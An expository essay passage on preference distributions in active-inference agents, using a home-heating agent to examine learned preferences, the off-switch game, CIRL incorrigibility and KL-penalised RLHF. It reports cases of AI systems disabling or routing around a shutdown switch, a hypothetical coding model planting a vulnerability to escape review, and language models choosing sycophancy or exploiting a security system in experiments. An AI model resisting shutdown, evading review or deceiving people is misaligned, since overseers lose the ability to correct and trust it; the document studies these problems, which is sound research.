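A maze of nine tiles can show that risk can favour an unfamiliar policy, because the effect follows from the formula. The formula also gives some idea of how the effect changes with more states. Suppose P* gives one state 0.98 and divides the remaining 0.02 evenly among the others. With three states, a policy certain to end in one of the wrong ones has a risk of 4.6 nats, and a policy about which the agent knows nothing has a risk of 2.0. With a thousand states, the figures are 10.8 and 3.9. The unknown policy's advantage over a known failure grows from 2.6 nats to 6.9, so there is no reason to expect the problem to disappear with more states.

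Whether this effect appears in a large system depends on how the system handles policies it hasn't tried. The calculation assumes flat predictions for unfamiliar policies. A neural network usually extrapolates from its experience instead, and its predictions may be confident and wrong, which would distort the risk in a different way. A large system also can't score every policy as these agents do. Ten actions over twenty steps give 10²⁰ policies, so the method for choosing which ones to consider may affect behaviour as much as P* does. Torresan and colleagues leave agents built from neural networks, and preferences over observations, to future work.

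The success rates are less likely than the mechanism to carry over to other settings. The 100% success rate from the eighth episode, for example, comes from ten agents using one learning rule in one maze. Grimbly and colleagues' plausible account of when reweighted preferences help failed on new layouts of the same six-by-six grid, even with the same kind of agent and three-step planner. A house with real weather and a resident who opens windows differs much more from either grid than those layouts did from each other. A designer would have to test a soft P* in that house to find out whether it works there, preferably starting with a simulation of the house that includes settings the agent has never used.

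## Where preference distributions come from

So far, the designer of the heating agent has written down the numbers in P* directly. Ovalle and Lucas note that researchers also copy them from the reward of an existing task or extract them from expert demonstrations, and that much of the work of designing a reward then moves to designing P*. A designer can also ask the user, or let the agent form preferences from its own experience. The source affects which mistakes get into P* and how easy they are to find later.

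### Writing the numbers by hand

The designer picks a log preference for each outcome, in nats, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. In *Active Inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues did this for their version of FrozenLake, a standard test problem, in which an agent crosses a frozen lake to fetch a Frisbee. The lake had nine squares, with the Frisbee on one of two particular squares and a hole on the other. They gave the Frisbee 4 nats and the hole −4, which makes the Frisbee about 3,000 (e⁸) times as probable as the hole under P*. With these preferences, the agent fetched the Frisbee in nearly every episode.

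The effect of a nat is hard to judge by intuition. Changing the pair to 5 and −5 raises the ratio to about 22,000, though the adjustment looks small. On the lake this would hardly matter, because the agent heads for the Frisbee either way. In a house where P* covered both warmth and fuel, one extra nat against cold could decide whether the agent heats on a mild evening. The designer would have no obvious way to tell which number was right, although hand-written numbers are at least easy to find and change.

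### Copying a reward

A designer who already has a reward function can convert it into a preference distribution with the exponential formula. Sajid, Ball and colleagues tried this on the lake with several reward schemes, counting −100 points as −ln 5, or about −1.6 nats. They had to choose this conversion rate, because points have no fixed value in nats. The table gives averages for 100 agents over 100 episodes each. Reaching the Frisbee scored 100, and an episode lasted at most 15 moves.

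| Reward for Frisbee | Reward for hole | Average score | Average moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 44.0 | 8.7 |
| 0 | −100 | 0 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 99.5 | 3.1 |
| 100 | −100 | 99.5 | 3.0 |

An agent whose only preference was to avoid the hole never fetched the Frisbee. According to its model, the hole could be on either of two squares, one of which held the Frisbee, so the agent stayed away from both until time ran out. Two kinds of reinforcement learning agent did the same under the same reward. The reward was converted into P* correctly, but it gave no credit for fetching the Frisbee, so P* didn't favor fetching it either. Similarly, a heating agent would leave the boiler off if its P* came from a controller that was only penalized for overheating.

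### Learning from an expert

Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, object to the common practice of centring P* on the final goal at every time step. In MountainCar, another standard problem, a car has to reach a hilltop but must first drive away from it. A P* centred on the hilltop penalises that first move.

They instead recorded an expert and collected 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations. A neural network learned from these pairs how probable each next observation is, given the present one. This conditional distribution, P*(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ), serves as the preference, and the agent receives the reward

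R = ln P*(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ) + a term for information gained.

The car may now prefer to be further from the hilltop in the next second, because that is what the expert saw next from the same position. An agent with a hand-set goal learned little in MountainCar and learned more slowly in CartPole, where it balances a pole on a moving cart. In a third problem, Shin and colleagues couldn't define a hand-set goal clearly enough to test one. The information term made little difference overall. Copying the expert's actions, without any P*, did about as well in MountainCar and better in CartPole. Shin and colleagues concede that their method was unstable and that they tested it only on simple problems.

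Their experts were programs that other people had already trained with reinforcement learning. The demonstrations therefore indirectly reflected the reward used in that training, and an expert trained on a bad reward would pass on its mistakes as well as its skill.

Human experts have reasons that don't appear in the record. Suppose a carer used to turn the heating off at nine on weekday mornings because the resident was leaving for a day centre. A comfortable reading at nine was followed by a cold one at ten on five days out of seven. An agent that learns from the clock and the thermometer gives cold at ten o'clock a log preference of ln(5/7), or −0.34, and comfortable ln(2/7), or −1.25. When the day centre closes for a fortnight, the agent lets the house go cold while the resident is at home. More recordings of the same routine would only make the agent more certain of the 5/7 estimate.

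An agent that learns preferences by copying a person can also mistake the person's wish for its own. A reader's comment on the essay *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* gives the example of an agent that infers a reward from watching a coffee drinker and learns to drink coffee, when the person wanted help making it. The essay itself raises the harder problem that human minds may be predictive systems made of several parts, which would cause trouble for some methods of learning values. The commenter is more hopeful, and thinks aligning with many sub-agents would be manageable if someone could find a fair way to divide things between them. Finding that division would be most of the work in aligning an agent with a resident who wants both warmth and an open window.

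### Asking the resident

The simplest way to ask users for their preferences is to have them set a value directly, as users of the EcoNet thermostat do with target temperatures. In *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction*, Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein go further and treat the user and the computer as two active inference agents, each with its own preferences and each part of the other's environment. The computer's generative model can include a model of the user, so that the computer can predict how she will respond before it acts. The paper is theoretical, with no implementation or results, and it lists how to represent human preferences among the open challenges.

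Even a cooperative user leaves some of P* undetermined. Suppose the resident says that an hour in a hot house is twice as bad for her as an hour in a cold one. If comfortable has a reward of 0 and cold has −c, then hot has −2c, and the formula gives a P* for any c:

| c | Cold | Comfortable | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 2.25 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Her answer fits both rows. With c = 2.25 it reproduces the designer's P*, while with c = 1 an agent that matches distributions would aim to have the house cold a quarter of the time. Someone has to ask her another question, for instance about gambles, or choose c for her.

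She may also say she is warm enough when she isn't, as people do when they worry about the bill or don't want to be a nuisance. And because the agent's actions affect what she says, an agent that preferred satisfied answers could get more of them by asking only on warm afternoons. Still, asking is the only source here that could have uncovered the 18-degree mistake, because it lets her say that she is freezing.

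### Learning from the agent's own experience

An agent can also start with no preferences and learn them. The usual tool is a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over probability distributions, which the agent stores as one count per outcome. After each episode it updates the counts by

dᵢ ← dᵢ + α × (number of times outcome i occurred),

where α is a learning rate. On average, the preference for an outcome is its share of the total count:

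P*(i) = dᵢ / Σ dⱼ.

Suppose the heating agent starts with a count of 1 for each state and has α = 1. The boiler is broken for the first ten hours, and the house is cold for seven of them and comfortable for three.

| | Cold | Comfortable | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting counts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Starting P* | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Counts after ten hours | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| P* after ten hours | 0.615 | 0.308 | 0.077 |

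The engineer then repairs the boiler, so that an hour of heating again makes a cold house comfortable with probability 0.8. Under the learned P*, turning the heating on has a risk of 0.540 nats and leaving it off has a risk of 0.486, so the agent slightly favours leaving it off. If it leaves the heating off for ten more hours, the counts become 18, 4 and 1, and the risks become 0.948 for turning it on and 0.245 for leaving it off. Each hour without heating gives the agent less reason to turn it on. If the house had been comfortable for seven of the first ten hours and cold for three, the same agent would have come to prefer comfort.

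The same rule would be a sound way to update a belief prior, but here it turns a broken boiler into a goal.

Sajid, Ball and colleagues ran this kind of agent on the frozen lake, starting from counts of 1 and with no set preferences. In some trials the agent happened to fall into the hole first. It couldn't leave until the episode ended, so it kept observing itself in a hole and learned to prefer holes. In other trials it kept finding the Frisbee and learned to prefer that. When they let agents learn the layout of the lake as well, an agent explored for a while, learned to prefer holes, and after five trials went straight to a hole.

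They don't consider the hole-seeking agents failures. In their view, an agent succeeds if it learns a consistent way of behaving and keeps to it, though they accept that someone with a particular reward in mind wouldn't want this. Their view seems a fair description of how a creature might settle into a niche, but it can't serve as a specification, because two agents with identical code ended up with opposite preferences.

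Pepper, a method for agents built from neural networks, applies the idea on a larger scale. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) first trained a model of the environment and froze it, so that any later change in behaviour came from the preferences. On a lake whose map never changed, the agents settled into a small area. When the map changed every 20 steps, they explored most, because they kept meeting states they hadn't counted before. When it changed at every step, they again stopped exploring and headed for one of two favourite places, whatever the map.

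In a three-dimensional version, a small room with coloured floor tiles and grey walls, the agents learned to prefer looking at the walls. An agent that started next to a wall stayed there. This is the dark-room problem again, because a learned P* doesn't protect against it as a fixed one did. Deleting old counts kept the agents exploring, but it avoids wrong preferences only by keeping the agents from settling on any preference.

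Sajid, Tigas and colleagues acknowledge that without a reward, the designer loses the only clear way to control the agent. They would therefore not use Pepper in a self-driving car unless someone first established precise preferences under supervision.

### Preferring whatever has been frequent

Sometimes a preference for the familiar produces competent behaviour. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL* (short for surprise minimising reinforcement learning), had an agent fit a distribution p to the states it had visited so far in an episode. Its reward for each new state is

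r(sₜ) = ln pₜ₋₁(sₜ),

the log of the probability that the distribution gave to that state before updating. Frequent states therefore earn more. The agent also receives the current distribution as an input, so it can learn to accept surprise now if this makes later states more familiar.

After training, the agent played Tetris almost perfectly without receiving the score. Clearing rows keeps the board looking much the same, while blocks left to pile up form many different patterns. The same reward taught agents to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom and a simulated humanoid to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Agents rewarded for novelty did badly because a messy Tetris board is full of new patterns and there are many ways to fall off a cliff.

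Berseth and colleagues point out that these tasks all have unstable environments, so an agent that does nothing useful soon meets surprises. In a static environment SMiRL may find a trivial way to keep things the same, which is why they expected it to do poorly on most Atari games. A house is in between. Without heating, its temperature drifts with the weather, so the agent has a reason to hold it steady but no reason to choose 21 degrees over 12. If the house spends the start of the episode at 12 degrees, the agent will act to keep it there.

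A designer can steer a SMiRL agent towards the right states by adding examples of them to its distribution beforehand. Berseth and colleagues did this with pictures of desired Tetris boards, and with eight recordings of walking, which helped a humanoid learn to walk with fewer falls. The designer also chooses what counts as the state, and they found that this choice strongly affects behaviour. In both steps, the designer is again specifying what the agent should prefer. SMiRL may be more useful as a supplement to a goal than as a source of one. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added SMiRL to an energy-related reward with a weight of about 0.12. In its simulations, energy use was steadier than with the same algorithm without SMiRL.

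### Learning morals by predicting people

The hole-seeking and wall-gazing agents learned their preferences from whatever happened to them. An agent that learned to predict people might acquire better ones, and Ratoff (2021) argues in *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?* that it would. Predictive processing is the theory that minds work by minimising prediction errors, and active inference extends it to action. Ratoff worries about "bad actors" who won't bother to give an AI good values, so he wants a reason to expect good values even from their systems.

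He claims that any future AI with general intelligence will have a predictive processing architecture, because people will choose to build it that way, because it is the easiest option, or because no other architecture can support general intelligence. He also claims that such an AI will come to share human moral motives, such as valuing humanity as an end and avoiding harm, whatever motives it starts with. In his critic Beren Millidge's reconstruction, the AI acquires these motives from data on human behaviour. The agent learns and acts by minimising prediction error. Most recorded human behaviour is fairly moral, and it contains no successful attempts to take over the world. An agent that predicts such behaviour and acts to make its predictions true will therefore behave in much the same way.

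Millidge, who also worked on the comparison of the divergence and evidence objectives, replied in 2022. He grants that an agent trained only to match human data would probably be safe, as would one trained by any other method that maximises the likelihood of the data, with or without predictive processing. But such an agent would act like an average person, and people who build a superintelligence want it to do things humans can't.

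Millidge's main objection is that predictive processing has an agent reduce prediction errors but doesn't specify what the agent compares to get them. If the agent compares what it senses with what it predicted from human data, it imitates people. If it compares the state of the world with a desired state, it pursues the desired state, which can be anything the designer chooses. Engineers who build controllers this way make the second comparison and write the desired state as a prior distribution, P*. Millidge concludes that Ratoff's agent is no exception to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence, because predicting human data is only one of many goals it could have.

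If the heating agent were trained to predict how ordinary households behave, it would heat the house as they do, perhaps to 18 degrees, but this resident needs 21. With a P* centred on 21, it would do better for her than the average household would. But however many households it had studied, it would hold the house at 12 degrees if its P* were centred there.

Ratoff's claim about motives is only partly right. An agent that imitates people should act much as they do in situations that the data cover. But it would also imitate the cruelty in the data, and no record shows how a decent person would use abilities that no person has had. The claim fails on the phrase his argument most needs, "whatever motives it starts with". Evidence about people won't change a fixed P*. A learned P* does change, but the frozen lake shows that it follows what is frequent, whether or not that is good. It would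 follow human conduct only if a designer decided to count human conduct and chose whose conduct to count.

Millidge's claim about architecture matters less than it seems to, because the architecture leaves the goal open even if every future AI has it. Language models may be the closest thing to his agent. In his interview with Filan, Kulveit describes their initial training, which teaches them to predict text, as a strange edge case of predictive processing, without the fast loop in which an action changes what the agent perceives next. Millidge calls pure imitators "generally useless at best", which seems too harsh, since much of language models' ability comes from predicting human text. But developers then train these models towards other objectives, as Millidge expected.

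Millidge's later essay, *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), comes a little closer to Ratoff. Millidge argues that people acquire their values mostly as concepts, through language and largely without supervision, and that these concepts come to guide behaviour partly because people copy what others do and approve of. On this view, an agent can learn what people mean by kindness through prediction. But the essay also ties human values to low-level reward signals, and a machine has only the signals somebody builds into it. Ratoff's bad actor could still build a predictive processing agent that understands human morality and write any P* into it.

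## When the agent's prior about human wishes is wrong

Evidence doesn't correct a mistake in P*, such as the lower limit of 18 degrees for a resident who needs 21, and better planning can make its effects worse. Suppose the resident plugs in an electric heater for two hours every evening. A simple agent reacts only to the last reading, so it takes an hour to turn the radiators down, and she gets one warm hour. An agent that has learned her routine and plans ahead turns the radiators down just as she plugs the heater in, so the house stays at 18. This agent can predict when she will use the heater, but it never treats her using it as a sign that she wants a warmer house.

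In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan (2024), who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, describes the same problem in language models. She explains that the goals models learn today are imperfect, but the models can't yet pursue them well in unfamiliar situations. She imagines a coding model that learns to get its changes deployed because people rewarded it when that happened. Later its owners check less of its work, and its best plan is then to plant a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review. Dragan expects such a model to know that people would object, but that knowledge doesn't stop the model, because respecting their objections isn't part of its goal.

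An agent with a fixed P* also has a reason to stop people from switching it off. If it is off on a cold morning, the house stays cold, which has a risk of 2.408 nats under the earlier P*, compared with 0.105 for reliable heating. An agent that can disable the switch therefore lowers its risk by doing so, even though nobody gave it a preference for staying on.

### An agent that has to find out what she wants

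One proposed remedy is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. In an assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and an agent share the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The agent starts with a prior over possible rewards and revises it by watching what she does. For the heating agent, "she wants the heating on" becomes a hidden state, like "the house is cold", and her behaviour is an observation the agent uses to infer it.

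In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask whether such an agent would let a person switch it off. The agent has a plan worth U to the human, and U may be negative. It can carry out the plan immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose heating the house is worth 1 if the resident wants it and −1 if she doesn't, and the agent gives probability p to her wanting it. Acting at once is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. If she always makes the right choice, waiting is worth p, because she allows the heating when she wants it and stops it when she doesn't. Waiting therefore beats acting by 1 − p, and it beats switching off by p. In general, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

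Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0)},

which is positive whenever the agent thinks that U could be either positive or negative. Even an agent that is 99.9% sure she wants heating will wait.

This works only because her choice carries information. If lightning switched the agent off with a fixed probability q, waiting would be worth (1 − q)(2p − 1), which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name two conditions for deferring: the agent is uncertain what the human wants, and it assumes she is good at choosing what she wants.

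People sometimes press the wrong button. Suppose the resident switches the heating off on 80% of the mornings when she doesn't want it, and by mistake on 4% of the mornings when she does. Waiting is now worth 0.96p − 0.2(1 − p).

| Agent's prior that she wants heating | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.800 | 0.844 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.959 |

The agent with a prior of 0.90 waits for her, but the agent with a prior of 0.999 goes ahead without giving her the chance to object. It expects to lose more from her mistakes than it would gain from her corrections. The two options are equally good at a prior of about 0.952.

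Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar result for an agent whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the plan go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess. If μ is 1 and π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U)), then Δ is about −0.1 when σ is 1 and about 0.2 when σ is 2. The human is equally reliable in both cases, and only the agent's confidence differs.

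In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty about its customer. Adding more uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the agent is too sure

Suppose both agents leave the switch working, and one morning she uses it. With the figures above, she is 20 times as likely to do this if she doesn't want heating as if she does. By Bayes' rule, each agent divides its odds that she wants heating by 20. The agent that was 99.9% sure goes from 999 to 1 to about 50 to 1, so it is still 98% sure. The agent that was 90% sure goes from 9 to 1 to 0.45 to 1, so it is now 31% sure. If unwanted heating is as bad as wanted heating is good, the agent that started at 99.9% turns the heating back on, and the agent that started at 90% leaves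 it off.

If she presses the switch again and each agent treats the press as independent evidence about the same wish, the odds fall by another factor of 20.

| Prior that she wants heating | After one press | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 71% | 11% |
| 99.9999% | 99.998% | 99.96% | 99.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 99.9% agent overrides her twice and gives way the third time. The agent in the third row needs five presses. The agent in the last row gives zero probability to her not wanting heat, so no amount of evidence can raise that probability. Treating the presses as independent evidence is also generous. If the agent attributes the first press to confusion, it may attribute the rest to the same confusion and learn almost nothing from them.

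Overriding her is sometimes right. If she really wants heating on 999 mornings out of 1,000, then 98% of her presses are slips, and an agent that ignores them serves her well. But if she wants heating on only 90% of mornings, 69% of her presses are correct. An agent that assumes the 99.9% figure makes the same calculation in both cases. Over a winter it could notice that its prior is wrong, because it expects about four presses in 100 mornings and would see about twelve. This helps only if its model allows for the prior being wrong.

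The stakes matter as much as the prior. If the agent thought that unwanted heating was 100 times as bad as wanted heating was good, it would respect the switch as long as its prior odds were below 2,000 to 1, so the 99.9% agent would obey the first press. However, somebody would also have to get that ratio of 100 right.

The proof that the agent defers assumes that the agent's belief about U matches the real distribution of U, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the effects of a wrong model to later work. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes it easier to see how the two can differ, because in its formal model chance draws the real utility while the agent holds a subjective belief about it. The agent maximises the benefit it expects under that belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another gap in the original game, where the switch is the only source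 of information about what the human wants. An agent with other sources might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

### An error that evidence cannot reach

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers what happens if a programmer makes a mistake. The agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ describes the human's preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. The human knows θ, and the agent can learn it from her orders. The agent has the correct formula nine times out of ten. Otherwise, a sign error changes the formula to 2 + 52θ, which makes the risky action look worth 2 or 54. The agent has the right prior over θ but does not consider that the formula may be wrong.

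The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the human orders, since 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In the 5% of cases where the agent is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which lowers her average by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can raise it by at most 1.9, so she loses on average. Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty agent ignores that order too.

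More evidence about her wishes doesn't help either. If the agent learns from her orders that θ is 1, it prefers the risky action more strongly. A heating agent with the same sign error would turn the radiators down further the more clearly she showed that she was cold.

Carey then supposes the programmer hard-codes obedience to the shutdown order. The human can now earn 0.9 on average, by ordering the safe action first and shutdown if the agent disobeys. But the faulty agent will avoid the point where she can give the shutdown order if it can find a route around it. Giving the agent a large reward for shutting down makes healthy agents shut down as well. Giving it exactly what it would have earned by continuing works only if avoiding the order reduces the agent's reward. If avoiding the order brings even a trivial gain, the agent avoids it.

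Carey chose the size of the loss, and the conclusion that the human loses on average depends on that choice. With a loss of 20 instead of 50, the human would gain 0.45 on average, although the faulty agent would still ignore her. The example shows that the guarantee can fail, but not how often programmers make such errors.

Carey remarks that a trivial modification would produce the same problem with an erroneous prior, but he doesn't work this case out. The 99.9% agent corrects itself after three presses, while the agent with the sign error never does. A wrong prior is as bad as a wrong formula if it gives the truth zero probability, or if the agent does irreversible harm before it has seen enough evidence to correct itself, for example after the first press.

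Carey's more general objection seems right. People want a shutdown button for the occasions when everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the prior and the reward formula being free of errors. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, repeat the warning about inaccurate priors and report that no algorithm had yet given agents a reason to accept correction across a range of plausible toy examples. (Ways of limiting what an agent can do when its goal is wrong come later.)

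### Wishes the model leaves out

A prior can also exclude the human's true preferences because nobody thought to include them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that receives orders and decides whether to follow them. The agent describes each action by a list of features, assumes that the human's reward is a weighted sum of these features, and infers the weights from her orders. If the list is right and the human sometimes errs, the best agent of this kind does better than one that always obeys, because it can correct her mistakes.

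Suppose an agent controls a homeowner's boiler and assumes that she cares only about warmth and fuel. The boiler has low, middle and high settings, with equal steps of warmth and fuel between them. Whatever weights she gives the two features, the best setting is either low or high, unless all three tie. She orders the middle setting because the high one dries the air. Since no weights make the middle setting better than both others, the agent treats her order as a mistake and picks another setting. Even if she repeats the order all winter, the agent will never infer that she cares about dry air.

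Milli and colleagues simulated some agents with too few features and others with too many. Agents with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than an agent that obeyed every order. Agents with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than those with the right features, and still approached the best possible performance as they learned. These results favor including a feature when in doubt. A designer who is unsure whether the resident minds dry air loses little by including humidity, even if the resident doesn't mind.

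They also propose a test for missing features. The agent obeys the first ten orders. After each one, it infers the weights from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action by itself. If the agent has the right features and uses their preferred method of inference, the actions should nearly always match. If they match less often, the agent keeps obeying. In the simulations, this test helped agents with missing features and did not harm the others.

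Carey points out a case that the test misses. Suppose the agent's model treats "off" and "standby" as a single action, which the agent always carries out as standby. When the human orders "off", the agent finds that it predicted the order perfectly. It passes the test, stops deferring, and leaves the boiler on standby from then on.

A designer can leave things out too, and inverse reward design is meant for that situation. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the agent treat the written reward as evidence about the one the designer intended. They assume that a designer is likelier to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the settings the designer had in mind:

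P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V).

V is the value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in those settings, as measured by the intended reward. β is how good the agent assumes the designer is at writing the reward. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over intended rewards.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who trains a robot on grass and dirt and doesn't mention lava in the reward, because there isn't any. A robot that takes the reward literally drives through any lava it later meets. The inverse reward design robot reasons that the designer would have written the same reward whether or not lava mattered, so the omission isn't evidence either way. It stays uncertain about lava and, because it plans cautiously, goes round it. In a harder version, the designer has built no way of recognising lava, but the robot still avoids it by working from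 the raw sensor data.

The heating agent could treat its air vents in the same way. Suppose the designer tested it in a house whose vents were always open, and wrote a reward that covers only warmth and fuel. The agent starts with a 50% probability that the designer cares about stale air, and the written reward doesn't change this, because the tests could not have revealed a difference. In the resident's house, the vents can close. Closing them gains 1 in fuel if stale air doesn't matter and loses 10 if it does, which averages −4.5. The agent therefore leaves them open, whereas an agent that took the reward literally would close them to save fuel.

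The method helps much less with the 18-degree limit. The designer did test temperatures, and someone who wanted 21 would have seen the house settle at 18 and changed the number. The agent therefore concludes that the designer meant 18, and a higher β makes it more certain. It could conclude otherwise only if it knew that the designer had assumed a healthy resident during the tests, and if it also allowed that a frail resident might need a different temperature.

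Dragan similarly argues that keeping a full distribution over rewards helps with accidental patterns in human feedback, but that systematically biased feedback still leads the agent to the wrong answer. Suppose the resident is cold but worried about the bill, so she says she is fine whenever the agent asks. The agent starts at even odds that she is warm enough, and believes she is three times as likely to say she is fine if she is warm enough as if she is not. After five such answers, the odds are 243 to 1, and the agent is 99.6% sure that she is warm enough. Its prior was reasonable, but its model of how she answers was wrong, so each answer made it more confident in a false belief.

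### When a wrong model produces its own evidence

An agent's behaviour also affects what evidence it gets. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain why language models flatter and deceive. It applies Berk-Nash rationalizability, a concept from economics that describes agents that reason well with a model that can't represent the truth.

An agent takes an action a and observes a result y, which has true probability Q(y|a). The agent can consider only the models Q_θ in some set, and the set is misspecified if none of them matches Q. The agent adopts the model in this set with the smallest KL divergence from Q, averaged over the actions it has been taking. It then chooses the best action according to that model. An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if taking it produces evidence that makes it look best. An action is rationalizable if it belongs to a set of actions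 that the agent can justify using beliefs formed from actions in the same set. This condition is weaker and allows for behaviour that never converges.

Xu and colleagues apply the idea to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. People approve of agreement with probability p_S and of honest correction with probability p_H. The agent assumes p_S and p_H add up to 1, so agreement gets approval with probability θ and correction with probability 1 − θ.

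Suppose the true approval rates are p_S = 0.6 for agreement and p_H = 0.8 for honesty. An agent that always agrees sees 60% approval, sets θ to 0.6, and concludes that honesty would get only 40%. It therefore keeps agreeing and never learns that honesty would do better. An agent that is always honest sees 80% approval, concludes that agreement would get 20%, and stays honest. If the true rates are instead 0.3 and 0.4, whichever behaviour the agent tries, it expects the other to do better, so it switches back and forth. By the theorem, honesty is the only lasting behaviour when p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below it. If the agent's model were correct, it would be enough for p_H to be greater than p_S.

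The deception model is closer to the switch example. Deceiving successfully earns 100, getting caught costs 100, and honesty earns 10, so deception pays if the chance of getting caught is below

(100 − 10) / (100 + 100) = 0.45.

The agent's estimate of the chance must stay within a fixed range. If the range is 0 to 0.1 and the true chance is 0.8, the estimate stops at 0.1. The agent then values deception at 80, when the true value is −60, and never stops deceiving. This is another prior with a zero in it, since the agent gives no probability to any chance above 0.1. If the whole range lies above 0.45, the agent is always honest. If the range includes values on both sides of 0.45, honesty is stable, but the agent can still justify deception with an optimistic belief that it hasn't tested.

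Xu and colleagues tested the sycophancy model by giving six language models questions from users with false beliefs, such as that the earth is flat. At each of 50 steps, a model chose to agree with the user or correct them, and received a score of 0 or 1 with probabilities the experimenters had set. It could see its last ten choices and scores. The models were almost always honest when honesty scored well and agreement badly, and almost always sycophantic when the reverse was true. Results varied widely between runs when both scored well, and the models switched between the two most often when both scored badly.

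The theorem predicts this pattern, but other explanations also fit it. A model that repeated an answer after a 1 and changed it after a 0 would also switch often when both scores were low and give long runs of the same answer when both were high, even if it had no beliefs about how agreement relates to honesty. Xu and colleagues assume that the language models start out confusing satisfaction with agreement, but didn't measure this. The reward was the variable that moved the models from honesty to sycophancy.

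In the deception experiment, the same six models chose between exploiting a security system and reporting the flaw, with the payoffs above. Xu and colleagues set the "priors" by writing them into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives at the start. The optimistic prompt put the risk of getting caught below 10% and included an instruction to "rarely update this belief, even after failures". The pessimistic prompt put the risk above 90% and added that safety was the model's highest priority. Models with the optimistic prompt exploited the system nearly every time, even when the true chance of getting caught approached 100%, while those with the pessimistic prompt almost never exploited it, even when there was no chance of getting caught.

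Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on an agent's priors and not on the size of its rewards. The experiment supports this only weakly, because a model that doesn't update after being told not to may simply be following instructions. The pessimistic prompt also changed both the model's goal and its beliefs. A better test would be to give a model its prior through training or examples and then check whether failures change its behaviour.

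The theorem doesn't support the conclusion either, because behaviour in this model depends on both the prior and the rewards. The theorem shows that the true chance of getting caught may not matter, but the threshold of 0.45 comes from the rewards. If the penalty for getting caught were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.08. The optimistic agent, after learning had raised its belief to 0.1, would then value deception at −10 and choose honesty.

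Xu and colleagues recommend building agents that can't hold the beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. This could work where a designer knows which beliefs are dangerous, as with beliefs about the chance of getting caught. It's harder to apply to beliefs about what a person wants. For example, a designer who feared overheating might build a heating agent that couldn't believe the resident wanted more heat. If the resident then turned the thermostat up, the agent would treat this as a mistake.

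## The reference policy as a prior in language-model training

Developers of language models often use a milder restraint than ruling out a belief altogether. They leave every behaviour possible but penalise the model for doing things an earlier version would rarely have done.

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it to give answers that people approve of, commonly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns from their choices to score answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reference policy is usually the model as it was before this last stage, and training penalizes the model more as it diverges from that policy.

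### The penalty and its optimum

Without a penalty, training would aim at a model that always gives the same answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that expected reward is highest when all the probability is on the top-scoring text. This would hold even for a perfect reward, because any other text lowers the average.

With the penalty, the developer maximises

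J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β KL(π‖π₀).

Here π(x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer x, π₀ is the reference policy, r is the reward, and β is the price of one nat of divergence. To find the best π, define

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β ln[π*(x)/π₀(x)] + β ln Z. When we substitute this into J, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

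J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. It has the same form as a preference distribution built from a reward and a non-uniform p₀, with β as the temperature.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole course of action instead of a single answer. A course can be unlikely under the reference policy even if every step in it is ordinary, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For example, a course of ten steps, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 0.001.

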